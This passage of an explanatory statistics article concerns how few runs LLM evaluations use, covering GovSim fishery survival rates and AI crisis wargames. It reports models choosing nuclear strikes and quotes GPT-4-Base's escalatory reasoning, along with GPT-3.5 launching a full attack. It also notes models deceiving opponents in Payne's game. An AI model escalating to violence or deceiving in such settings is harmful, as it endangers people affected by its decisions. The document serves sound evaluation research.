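As with pooled models, whether pooling scenarios is appropriate depends on what the rate is supposed to describe. If it is the average of these three scenarios, each with equal weight, pooling is legitimate, and the 15-run interval may even be wider than necessary. Each scenario always contributes exactly five runs, so differences between scenarios do not add to the chance error. With p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the true rates in the three scenarios, the variance of the average is

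[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃)] / 45.

With GPT-4o's observed rates, the standard error is 9.4 points, compared with 12.9 when all 15 runs are treated alike. The smaller figure is hard to trust because it depends on treating the fishery's five survivals in five runs as a true rate of exactly 100%, the same mistake that shrinks the bell-curve interval to a point.

If the rate is instead meant to describe how GPT-4o manages shared resources in general, the sample is three scenarios, with rates of 100%, 20% and 40%. Their average is 53%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 103 points, which covers every possible rate. More runs in the same three scenarios would not narrow the interval much.

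Survival rates can differ greatly between scenarios that share the same mathematics. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) adds a version in which housemates have to remove trash before it makes the house unlivable. GPT-4o-mini and three Llama models survived every run of this version, though they never survived the fishery. The agents also discussed taking turns, which they had not done in the fishery.

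Two studies outside GovSim handle this problem in ways that GovSim's users could copy. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), on when language models intervene to protect someone, reports a Wilson interval for each combination of model and condition, based on 30 responses. It warns that these intervals cover only chance variation within a combination and do not support conclusions about other scenarios, because the study tested only one. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), on strategic reasoning in games, reports both Wilson intervals that treat all trials as independent and intervals that group trials with the same game and settings. The grouped intervals were typically 4.1 times as wide for single models and 7.6 times as wide for all models pooled. An interval's width grows with the square root of the design effect, so a factor of 4.1 means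 a design effect of about 17.

### What five seeds change at temperature zero

Piatti and colleagues ran every scenario with five random seeds at temperature zero. At that temperature, the choice of words involves no random draw, so the seed doesn't affect it. Hydari and Iqbal explain that seeding addresses only the randomness of sampling, and that differences caused by hardware and servers need other remedies.

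Randomness in the simulation cannot explain the mixed results either. In the published description of the environment, chance enters through the random handout of fish when demand exceeds the stock. The handout empties the lake, so it can happen only in the month a run collapses. It affects who gets the last fish but has no effect on whether the run survives.

The differences in survival probably came from the computers running the models. Piatti and colleagues acknowledge that some randomness remained because the software for running models does not guarantee identical results and they had no control over the commercial services. One known cause is that servers process requests in batches of varying size. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines another, which remains even when a server handles one request at a time. If a new request opens with the same text as an earlier one, the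 server can reuse stored work, which changes how it groups the remaining calculations. A GovSim agent's prompts repeat the same rules every month, so servers can reuse work between them.

This variation can be large enough to affect a benchmark result. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy on the same test questions varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only the software that runs the model moved scores by up to 16.6 points.

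Each model's runs have to be checked to see whether five runs count as five separate draws. GPT-4o's runs clearly differed from each other. In the pasture and the river, some survived and others collapsed. In the fishery, all five survived, but the average catch per agent varied, with a mean of 71.4 tons and a standard deviation of 7.7 tons. It is reasonable to treat these runs as separate draws, although runs that used the same servers at the same time may have been more alike than runs on different days.

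Llama-3-8B's five runs in the fishery had a standard deviation of zero for survival time, catch, equality between agents and rate of overfishing, so they look like one run recorded five times. Claude-3 Haiku's runs in the fishery also had identical rates of overfishing, but differed slightly in how equally the agents shared the fish. This would happen if the agents made the same requests each time and only the random allocation differed.

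The binomial formulas don't apply when runs are copies of one another. If a setup is fully deterministic, every run after the first gives the same outcome and adds no information. The outcome might still change with different names, a reworded rule or a slightly smaller lake, and only runs that vary those details can reduce that uncertainty. A researcher who wants to know how often a model collapses in normal use also needs to run it at the temperature people normally use.

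### Repeating the fishery with three runs

Curvo and colleagues repeated part of the 2024 study in about 70 hours of computing time. They tested eight of the original models in the fishery only, with and without an added warning about what happens if everyone overfishes. They ran each setting three times, which they considered enough to check whether their results fell within the original study's margin of error. They acknowledged that readers might see the small number of runs as a limitation.

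Without the warning, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo survived all twelve months in every run, as they had in 2024. Runs with GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and four Llama models collapsed within two months. Curvo and colleagues conclude that their results support the original claim that only the largest models can sustain the lake.

The two studies agree, but three runs are a weak test of a survival rate. If GPT-4o's true rate in the fishery were 70%, it would still survive three runs out of three 34% of the time. The exact interval for three out of three is 29.2% to 100%. Adding the five original runs gives eight survivals in eight runs and an interval of 63.1% to 100%, provided that the model and setup were the same in both studies. Together, the results make it likely that GPT-4o survives the fishery more often than not, but eight runs are too few to tell whether it fails one time in four or one time in a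 thousand.

For GPT-4-turbo, the three new runs may contain even less information. In all three, every agent caught 120 tons, the maximum that the lake can sustain. In the original runs, the average catch was 108.8 tons, with a standard deviation of 7.9.

The replication also could not test the 53.3% average, because Curvo and colleagues repeated only the scenario in which GPT-4o had never failed. The average depends on the pasture and river scenarios too, where GPT-4o's results were mixed. Five more runs in each of those would have been a stricter check.

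A smaller discrepancy shows that variation between runs does not capture all the uncertainty. Llama-3-70B lasted one month in all five original fishery runs and two months in all three new ones. Something that stayed constant within each study, such as the software, the hardware or the version of the model, must have differed between them.

The number of runs is uncertain in one part of the replication. Curvo and colleagues report five runs per model for their new experiments, but several of their survival rates are 0.3. Five runs can only give multiples of 0.2, whereas one survival in three runs rounds to 0.3. They also describe two failed runs and one success in a test of three DeepSeek-V3 agents with two GPT-4o-mini agents. Readers can often detect such inconsistencies by checking whether a rate is possible with the stated number of runs.

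### Newer models, similar numbers of runs

GovSim studies from 2026 use more recent models, but most still use five runs per model and setting. Rehm reports the largest set of survival results, from eight models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5. When fish were plentiful and the agents could not make rules, the stock lasted to the final round in 29 of 40 runs (72.5%, exact interval 56.1% to 85.4%). When the agents could write and vote on rules, it lasted in 34 of 40 (85.0%, exact interval 70.2% to 94.3%).

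By contrast, the 13 models in the main 2024 comparison survived 16 of 65 fishery runs, or 24.6%. The difference is too large to be chance, but it does not measure how much the models have improved, because the selection of models and the rules are also different. In Rehm's version, agents can starve, which gives them another reason to keep the lake healthy. Survival also depended heavily on how much fish there was. When the lake's capacity gradually fell from 100 to 65 units, the resource lasted in only 8 of 40 runs without rule-making (20.0%).

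These intervals apply to the average of eight models. For a single model with four survivals in five runs, the exact interval would be 28.4% to 99.5%.

Other studies from 2026 also use few runs. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which gives one agent more power over the resource than the others, calculates each survival rate from five runs. Shen and colleagues also used five runs per condition, at a temperature of 0.8, so their runs include random sampling. For one comparison with Qwen-3-32B, their bootstrap interval for the difference in an overall sustainability score was −13.7 to +63.4 points. Even this wide interval may be too narrow, because five runs can be resampled in only 126 distinct combinations.

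*Social Priors* (2026) has 15 runs per condition, like the 2024 study, but they are grouped differently. It tests whether descriptions of AI users change how language models cooperate, using models trained to be more prosocial or more antisocial. It repeats each type of training with three different seeds, and each resulting model plays the fishery five times at temperature zero. The reference model, which did not receive this training, has only five runs. A claim about the effect of the training therefore rests on three trained models per condition. If the correlation between runs of the same trained model were 0.5, the 15 runs would give about as much information as five independent runs.

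Some researchers measure success by the catch instead of survival. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents that could not communicate caught 400 units in total when each worked out a division of labor from its role and the situation, compared with 207 when they tried to predict one another's moves. A total catch distinguishes a group that nearly succeeded from one that emptied the lake in the first month, so each run provides more information than a yes or no. But a higher average catch does not show how often groups collapse, and a precise estimate of that rate still requires many runs. With a survival rate near 50%, a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires about 100 independent runs.

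## What it means when no catastrophe appears

Catastrophes are usually rarer than collapsed fisheries, so a small study may not record any. In the crisis simulation by Rivera and colleagues, for example, two of the five models never used a nuclear weapon.

### Nuclear strikes in the 2024 crisis game

In each run, the same model played all eight nations. The prompt told the nations' agents that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation. On each of the 14 days, every agent wrote up to 250 words of private reasoning, then chose up to three of the 27 actions and sent any number of messages. The two nuclear actions were a tactical strike and a full attack. Each run began with an invasion, a cyberattack or, in the neutral scenario, no conflict. Each of the five models played each scenario ten times.

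Newer models have long since replaced all five, so the results are now history:

| Model | Average escalation score, neutral | Nuclear actions per run, neutral | Invasion | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.78 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.79 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.87 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.44 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.10 | 20.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |

GPT-4-Base is GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its reasoning for one nuclear attack ended with "We have it! Let's use it."

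The escalation score is a poor guide to nuclear use because it is an average per nation and day, which rare strikes hardly change. Llama-2-Chat had the lowest score in the neutral scenario, although it used nuclear weapons in all three scenarios. Its four nuclear actions in ten neutral runs were worth 60 points each, but averaged over 1,120 agent-turns they added only 0.2 points to its score. GPT-4 scored more than twice as high in the neutral scenario without a single strike, entirely from posturing and non-violent escalation.

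### Why resampling zeros gives a margin of zero

For GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, the paper reports the share of nuclear actions as 0.00 ± 0.00% in every scenario. The 0.00% is exact, since one nuclear action in ten runs would have appeared as 0.10 in the average counts. The problem is the margin of zero, which, taken literally, means that ten runs were enough to establish the rate with certainty.

Rivera and colleagues calculated their margins with a bootstrap. For ten runs, this method draws ten results at random from the ten observed, allowing repeats, and averages them. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. If no observed run contains a nuclear action, every draw consists of ten zeros and every average is zero, so the interval has no width, whether the model's true rate is 0% or 20%.

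A single event abruptly widens the bootstrap interval. If one of ten runs includes a nuclear strike, the interval for the share of such runs is 0% to 30%. The lower limit is still wrong, because the true rate cannot be 0% once a strike has occurred.

If a model used nuclear weapons in 5% of its runs, about 60% of ten-run studies would record no strike. In all of those studies, the bootstrap interval would run from 0% to 0% and miss the true rate. The bell-curve interval also shrinks to zero width when every run has the same result, as it did for the models that never survived in the fishery simulation. Bowyer and colleagues show this happening on a real benchmark, a set of 20 questions that tests how well models use software tools.

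### The rule of three

A sound upper bound starts with the probability of the observed result. If each run has a probability p of including a nuclear strike, the chance that n independent runs all pass without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Any rate above this limit would have produced at least one strike more than 95% of the time. The limit comes from an exact 95% interval that puts the whole 5% on one side, because the lower limit for a count of zero is always zero. The two-sided intervals used for the fishery put 2.5% on each side, so their upper limits are somewhat higher.

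Taking logarithms of the first equation gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −2.996.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. It always gives a slightly higher value than the exact formula, so the error is on the safe side. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Runs without an event | Rule of three | Exact 95% upper bound | Chance of seeing no event if the true rate is 1% | Same, if the true rate is 5% |
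|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 90% | 60% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 74% | 21% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% | 55% | 5% |

GPT-4's ten runs without nuclear use in the neutral scenario are therefore consistent with a model that uses nuclear weapons in a quarter of such crises. The ten runs cannot rule out rates below 26%, but they do not show that a rate that high is likely.

Pooling the three scenarios gives GPT-4 thirty clean runs and an upper bound of 9.5% on the average rate across them. The bound holds even if the scenarios' rates differ, because unequal rates make thirty clean runs less likely than equal rates with the same average. The rate in any one scenario could still be as high as 26%.

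Adding Claude 2.0's thirty runs, which also had no nuclear use, would lower the bound to 4.9% for the average of the two models. That figure is harder to defend because the only reason to group these two of the five models is that neither used nuclear weapons, and a group chosen that way will tend to look safer than it is.

### How many clean runs a low rate requires

The same formula gives the number of clean runs needed to bring the upper bound below a chosen rate:

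| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 |

Lowering the upper limit on the catastrophe rate tenfold takes about ten times as many runs without a catastrophe. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, partially repeated the crisis game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and used more than 1,300 model calls for every ten runs. At that rate, 299 runs would take about 39,000 calls, and 3 million runs would take about 390 million.

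These numbers apply only if no event occurs. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for testing control programs whose inner workings the tester cannot see, gives the general formula. If k of n runs fail, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. With k = 0, this reduces to the formula above. With one failure, it takes 473 runs instead of 299 to bring the bound below 1%.

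A study can easily miss a rare catastrophe, even with more runs than most crisis simulations use. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, checks how often an agent can recover a given result over repeated attempts. To bound that rate at 5% with 99% confidence, the protocol requires 90 attempts without a success, and the audits used 96. If the true rate were 1%, there would still be a 38% chance of seeing no successes in 96 attempts.

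### When the bound holds

The bound depends on how researchers decide when to stop. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same formula to bound how often a detector of AI-written text wrongly flags human writing, requires a sample size fixed before anyone sees the results. Suppose researchers restart their count after every nuclear strike and publish once they have ten clean runs in a row. If the true rate of strikes is 30% of runs, each new set of ten has a 2.8% chance of being clean. The researchers would eventually get a clean set and publish a false bound of 26%. Studies that decide when to stop as results come in need methods designed for repeated looks at the data.

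The runs must also be independent. GS and colleagues reset their simulator before every run and draw a new starting state and new random disturbances, so that nothing carries over. Ten identical runs at temperature zero would count as one, and the upper bound on the catastrophe rate after one clean run is 95%.

Counting the wrong unit can make a record with no catastrophes look far stronger than it is. Suppose a benchmark gives a model 100 versions of each of 100 scenarios, and none of the 10,000 answers recommends nuclear use. Dividing 3 by the 10,000 answers gives an upper bound of 0.03%. Dividing 3 by the 100 scenarios gives an upper bound of 3% on the share of similar scenarios in which the model would recommend nuclear use at least once in 100 versions. The same caution applies to Payne's study, because Claude's record of never reaching full strategic war comes from a handful of games.

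However many runs end without a catastrophe, they bound the catastrophe rate only for the prompt and other conditions used in those runs. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier findings that rewording a crisis prompt changes the decisions models make, and that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English.

The method of choosing words is also part of the condition, and in this study it may have suppressed rare actions. Rivera and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9. At each step, the program keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 90% and discards the rest. In the earlier customer-service example, the agent had a 1.9% chance of denying the request at temperature 1. The other three options add up to 98.1%, so nucleus sampling would reduce that chance to zero.

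An agent in the crisis game could still reach a nuclear strike through its reasoning, which might make the strike a likely next step, but the sampling method blocks some other routes. Rivera and colleagues mention the setting as a way to limit random outliers. That is reasonable for estimating typical behavior, but in a study of rare catastrophes, the setting removes some of the events of interest.

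### The Bayesian reading

A Bayesian calculation gives the probability that the true rate is low, which the upper bound does not. The calculation needs a prior, a statement of how plausible each rate was before the study.

With a uniform prior, under which all rates are equally plausible, the plausibility of a rate p after n clean runs is proportional to (1 − p)^n. Scaling this so that the total probability is 1 gives the density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, and the probability that the true rate is above some value u is

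(1 − u)^(n+1).

Setting this to 5% gives u = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which equals the exact bound with one additional clean run. The bound is 23.8% after ten clean runs, 9.2% after thirty and 4.8% after sixty. Here it is correct to say that, given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound.

By the same calculation, the probability that the next run will include a nuclear strike is 1/(n + 2) after n clean runs, or 8.3% after ten. Ten clean runs are also too few to show that a model is safe. Under a uniform prior, they raise the probability that the true strike rate is below 1% from 1% to only 10.5%.

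Few people would consider a uniform prior a fair description of what they know. It assumes that a model that starts a nuclear war in 90 to 91% of crises is as plausible as one that does so in 0 to 1% of them. The next table compares it with two others. The optimistic prior has an average rate of 1% and density 99(1 − p)^98, which amounts to having already seen 98 clean runs. The pessimistic prior has density 2p, so higher rates are more plausible, and its average is 67%. Each figure is the rate that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below:

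| Clean runs | Optimistic prior | Uniform prior | Pessimistic prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 23.8% | 33.9% |
| 30 | 2.3% | 9.2% | 14.0% |
| 300 | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The highest bound is more than twelve times the lowest after ten runs and about twice the lowest after 300. An optimist who reports a bound of 2.7% after ten runs has learned almost nothing from them, because the bound was already 3.0% before the study.

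Other evidence can justify a prior, but here that evidence conflicts. GPT-4 took no violent actions in the neutral scenario, which suggests that it would launch nuclear strikes in well under a quarter of runs. But GPT-3.5, an earlier model from the same company, used nuclear weapons under identical instructions. A study that reports a Bayesian bound from ten runs should therefore show the bound under several priors.

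### When a few strikes appear

Llama-2-Chat's average of 0.4 nuclear actions per neutral run means four actions in ten runs. All four could have come from a single run in which nations retaliated against each other, or from four separate runs with one each. The share of runs that turned nuclear would be 10% in the first case and 40% in the second.

Rivera and colleagues released the logs of individual runs, which record where each strike occurred. The published margin already allows a rough estimate. They report that 0.20% of Llama-2-Chat's actions were nuclear, plus or minus 0.24 percentage points. The more the strikes are concentrated in a few runs, the more the runs differ and the wider the margin. If every run has about the same number of actions, the margin should be about 1.96 times the standard deviation of the ten percentages, divided by √10:

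| Runs with a nuclear action | Split of the four actions | Expected margin, percentage points | Exact 95% interval for the share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.3% to 44.5% |
| 2 | 3 and 1 | 0.28 | 2.5% to 55.6% |
| 2 | 2 and 2 | 0.25 | 2.5% to 55.6% |
| 3 | 2, 1 and 1 | 0.21 | 6.7% to 65.2% |
| 4 | 1 each | 0.15 | 12.2% to 73.8% |

The published 0.24 best fits two or three runs. For the invasion and cyberattack scenarios, the same method gives an estimate of three runs out of ten. All these figures are approximate because runs differ in length and the published margins are rounded.

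Applying the method to GPT-3.5 shows that a small percentage of nuclear actions can mean nuclear use in many of the runs. In the neutral scenario, which began without any conflict, 0.21% of its actions were nuclear. That was twelve actions in ten runs, and the reported margin of 0.14 points is too narrow for them to have come from fewer than about five runs. At least half of GPT-3.5's runs therefore probably included nuclear use.

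### What one strike proves

In one run, GPT-3.5 was playing the nation Red when its rival Purple acquired nuclear weapons. The model's private reasoning called for a full nuclear attack to remove the threat and establish Red's dominance in the region, and Red launched it. This run shows that GPT-3.5 could start a nuclear war under these instructions, a possibility that no number of runs without a nuclear attack could have ruled out.

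A single strike shows that strikes can happen but gives only a rough idea of how often. One strike in ten runs gives an exact 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 44.5%, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 400 to nearly 1 in 2. It does rule out extremely low rates, because if the true rate were one in a million, the chance of seeing a strike in ten runs would be about 1 in 100,000.

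Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and not "a comprehensive evaluation" of the risks, which accurately describes what ten runs per condition can provide. The study showed that three of the five models would sometimes use nuclear weapons, and its averages suggest large differences between models. It did not measure the risk for any model that never used them in its runs.

Stanford HAI's policy brief advises governments to hold off on using language models for real military and foreign-policy decisions until more research exists. Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict such use are premature. They ran Mistral-7B from the neutral scenario ten times under each of several settings. With the original prompt at temperature 1, the average was 0.08 nuclear actions per nation per run, or about six in the ten runs. When they added fewer than 50 words to the prompt, asking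 each nation to think privately about how to de-escalate before it acted, no nuclear actions occurred in ten runs.

How strongly this zero suggests that the new prompt worked depends on how many runs produced the original six actions. If one run produced all six, the underlying rate might be about 10%, and ten runs with no such action would occur 35% of the time even if the new prompt had no effect. If six different runs produced them, the rate would be about 60%, and the same result would occur by chance about 1 time in 10,000. In both cases, the upper bound on the rate with the new prompt is 26%.

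Elbaum and Panter have stronger evidence that the prompt reduces escalation in general. The average score fell from 6.37 to 2.76, a statistically significant drop, and violent escalation fell by more than 80%. These results support using such prompts, but they do not show that nuclear use has become rare enough to stop worrying about. A few runs can establish that some models use nuclear weapons in these games, which is enough to support the call for caution. Ten runs are too few to establish the low upper bound on the rate of nuclear use that would justify reassurance.

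### How developers publish zeros

Companies also report clean results when they test new models for dangerous abilities or harmful behavior. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, reviewed documents that eight AI developers published between January 2025 and August 2026. For each developer, Singh looked for the earliest document that reported a zero or near-zero result with a count, and recorded what the count referred to.

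Three documents gave a count, each in a different unit. OpenAI reported that o3-mini failed all ten attempts at one task involving AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of four reverse-engineering challenges, where a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded once in 30 attempts. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none of 13 challenges from Hack the Box, a cybersecurity training platform, with 5 to 30 attempts at each, depending on difficulty.

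The bound from the rule of three depends heavily on what counts as a trial. OpenAI's ten attempts give an upper bound of 26% on the success rate, but only for that one task. Anthropic's result could mean 120 failed attempts, which would give a bound of 2.5% if all were independent. But attempts at the same challenge share its difficulty, so a claim about similar challenges must be based on the four challenges tested. The upper bound on the share of such challenges that the model could solve within 30 attempts is then 53%. For Google DeepMind's 13 challenges, the corresponding bound is 21%. Singh warns against simply treating these counts of tasks and attempts as counts of independent trials.

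The claims selected for four other developers gave no denominator. Amazon reported that Nova Premier stayed within its safety thresholds, xAI reported that Grok 4 performed below professional level, and Meta reported that Llama 4 did not plausibly enable catastrophic risks. Microsoft reported a 0% rate of self-harm defects for Phi-4-Mini without saying how many tests there were or how it rounded the figure. If it rounded to whole percentages, four defects in 1,000 tests would also appear as 0%. Singh found no qualifying document for the eighth developer, Mistral, among 50 news posts.

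The audit examined only one claim per developer, so it cannot show how often claims omit the number of tests. Singh also notes that a developer whose selected claim omits the number may give it elsewhere.

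## Nuclear use in nearly every game: chance error and the design of the game

Small samples are less of a problem when an outcome occurs in almost every run. Payne's crisis study has only 21 games, but nearly all of them crossed the threshold for using nuclear weapons. That is enough to establish that nuclear use is common in this game, but even thousands more games under the same rules would not explain why.

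### How the game works

Payne modeled the two rival states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while State Beta has a larger army and 347 warheads. The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash.

The games use seven scenarios. In one, allies are watching for signs of weakness, and in two others a rising power challenges a declining one. These three can last up to 40 turns. The other four, which have deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, are a race for rare minerals, a standoff over a strategic territory, a fear that the enemy is about to launch a nuclear first strike, and a plot to overthrow the government.

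Every turn, each model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's next action, announces what it intends to do and then chooses what it will actually do. Neither side sees the other's announcement or choice until both have committed.

Each of the 30 actions on the ladder has a numerical value that the models do not see. Eight actions are concessions, one returns all forces to their starting positions, eleven apply diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and ten involve nuclear weapons. The lowest nuclear action, announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, has a value of 125. A tactical strike on a military target has a value of 450, a threat against major cities 850, and full strategic nuclear war 1,000.

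After both sides have chosen, the program shifts territory toward the side whose action is higher on the ladder, and it shifts more when the gap is larger. A lead of five points wins the game outright. Any action worth 125 or more also has a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of an accident that moves it one to three rungs up the ladder, depending on how high the model rated the risk of miscalculation.

No model chose a concession in any game. The most accommodating action they chose was a return to starting positions, which they chose 45 times, in about 7% of their decisions.

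### Which event the 95% counts

The paper gives the same figure, 95%, for two different events. Its overview of the results says that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games. A later discussion of the taboo against nuclear weapons says that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games.

The 95% figure has been reported for both tactical nuclear use and nuclear signalling. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies it to signalling in the headline but quotes Payne applying it to tactical use. The news site TechSpot reported that at least one side chose to deploy tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, give 95% for tactical use and also for signalling by at least one side, although at least one side signalled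 in all 21 games.

Payne's results for each model make it possible to check both figures. With two players per game, 21 games have 42 player-seats. Each model filled 14 of them, 12 against the other two models and 2 in its game against itself. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Highest level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 | All seats | Games with at least one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
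| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 14 | 14 | 13 | 41 of 42 | 21 of 21 |
| Tactical use (450 or more) | 12 | 11 | 9 | 32 of 42 | 20 of 21 |
| Strategic threat (850 or more) | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 of 42 | 16 of 21 |
| Strategic war (1,000) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 of 42 | 3 of 21 |

Both sides signalled in 20 of the 21 games, and only one side did in the other. Tactical use also occurred in 20 games. The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, which never went above 125. Both of the paper's statements are therefore correct, including the widely quoted one about tactical use.

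The news coverage still exaggerated how evenly the models behaved. Axios wrote that all of the models repeatedly used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all simulations, but GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in only 9 of its 14 seats. If 32 seats crossed it in 20 games, both sides crossed it in 12 games and only one side did in the other 8.

Even the count of 20 may be slightly too high. It includes every game that reached rung 450 or higher, and the rungs at 850 and 950 are threats. Payne mentions three times when a state made a strategic threat before either side had crossed the tactical threshold. If these occurred in three separate games and no strike followed, the models used nuclear weapons in 17 games, or 81%.

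Nuclear use made up a much smaller share of actions than of games. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, Payne's charts show that even the most aggressive model chose tactical strikes or higher rungs in at most 11% of its actions. This is compatible with nuclear use in 95% of games because an average game has about 31 actions.

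Some of the paper's smaller figures are inconsistent. For example, it reports comeback victories in twelve games, or "35%", which implies a total of 34 games, but a table in the same appendix lists 8 comebacks in 21 games. Payne published the code and full results, so other researchers can recount the figures.

### What 21 games can support

If the games were independent, the counts would give these exact 95% intervals:

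| Event | Games | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical threshold crossed | 20 of 21 | 76.2% to 99.9% |
| Nuclear weapons used, lowest estimate | 17 of 21 | 58.1% to 94.6% |
| Strategic threat made | 16 of 21 | 52.8% to 91.8% |
| Strategic war, including accidents | 3 of 21 | 3.0% to 36.3% |
| Strategic war chosen by a model | 1 of 21 | 0.1% to 23.8% |

Frequent nuclear use in this game is well supported, since even the lowest estimate of its rate is at least 1 in 2 games. The rate of strategic war is far less certain and could be anywhere from about 1 in 33 games to more than 1 in 3.

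Nothing carries over from one game to the next, but the games were played under different conditions. All three strategic wars happened when GPT-5.2 and Gemini played each other, in the first-strike and government-overthrow scenarios. Five of that pair's six games had a deadline, compared with three of Claude's six games against each opponent. A different schedule of matches could have changed the overall rate of strategic war even if each model's behavior had stayed the same.

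### Accidents and strategic war

GPT-5.2 never chose strategic war, worth 1,000, but accidents raised its choice to that level in two games. In one it had chosen a final nuclear warning (950), and in the other a campaign of tactical strikes (725), which the accident raised by three rungs, the largest jump possible. Only Gemini chose strategic war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game.

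Payne reports this distinction in the paper and again in a post for general readers, *Shall we play a game?* (2026). But the paper's table attributes all three wars to the models, and one passage says that GPT-5.2 "proved willing to reach 1000". The LessWrong critique is right to object to this and to point out that accidents can only escalate. There were 46 accidents, in 18 of the 21 games, and an accident could turn a nuclear threat into a tactical strike. The published counts do not show how many of the tactical strikes began that way.

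The program caused the unintended escalation in 86% of games by replacing the models' choices at random. TechSpot misread these accidents, reporting that the models had gone further than their own reasoning called for.

Payne describes 850 as Claude's ceiling and suggests that Claude learned it, because Claude never went to strategic war in 14 seats. The exact form of the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on Claude's rate of strategic war at 19.3%, or 20.6% if the two seats in Claude's game against itself count as one. Claude explained its choice of 850 several times, writing in one game that such a threat shows resolve without using strategic weapons. These explanations are some evidence that the limit was deliberate, but a model that went to strategic war in one game out of six could also have produced the same record.

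Luck also helped to keep Claude's count at zero. Payne counts ten instances in which Claude reached 850, where an accident of two or three rungs leads to strategic war. If the three sizes of jump are equally likely and the chance of an accident is 10%, each instance has a 6.7% chance of ending that way. The chance of escaping all ten times is

(1 − 0.067)^10 ≈ 0.50.

It is 71% at an accident rate of 5% and 35% at a rate of 15%. If only deliberate choices count, Claude and GPT-5.2 each have no strategic wars in 14 seats.

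### Error that more games cannot reduce

The intervals above cover only chance error, the gap between the observed rate and the underlying one. A second error arises when the game itself makes an outcome more or less likely than it would be in the situations a reader cares about. For an observed rate from n independent games, the two combine as

average squared error = (design error)² + p(1 − p)/n,

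where p is the underlying rate in the game as designed. Only the second term shrinks as n grows.

Suppose a model would use nuclear weapons in 50% of the crises that interest a defense ministry, but the rules of a simulation raise this to 80%. With 21 games, the chance error is typically about 9 percentage points and the total error about 31. With 2,100 games, the chance error falls below 1 point, but the total error is still about 30. The larger study would report a very narrow confidence interval around 80% rather than 50%.

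In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) compare a model's biases to a butcher's thumb on the scale. Weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a precise weight that is still too high, and repeating the runs likewise cannot reveal the model's biases. The comparison applies equally well to biases of the game.

Several features of Payne's game favor escalation. The side that takes the higher action gains territory. Until one side has crossed the tactical threshold, a threat against cities earns only as much territory as a lesser nuclear threat. After that, it earns its full value. Payne added this rule to keep threats distinct from use, but it also gives a state that wants to make effective threats a reason to use a nuclear weapon first. The models do not see the numbers, but they see the results of every earlier turn.

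The scenario texts also encourage nuclear use. The first-strike scenario tells both sides that hesitation means annihilation and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". The scenario about an overthrow of the government says that "all options must be considered". A strategic war in one of these scenarios is therefore weak evidence about what the model would do without such instructions.

These features are not errors if the question is how the three models play this game, which is close to Payne's stated purpose. Payne writes that the paper's main value lies in the reasoning behind the moves, such as how the models manage their reputations, deceive opponents and judge their own abilities. The paper presents simulation as a tool for exploring theories of crisis, provided that researchers first establish where models reason like humans and where they don't. Payne also writes that 21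 games are enough to identify major patterns but too few for statistical confidence in all of the findings.

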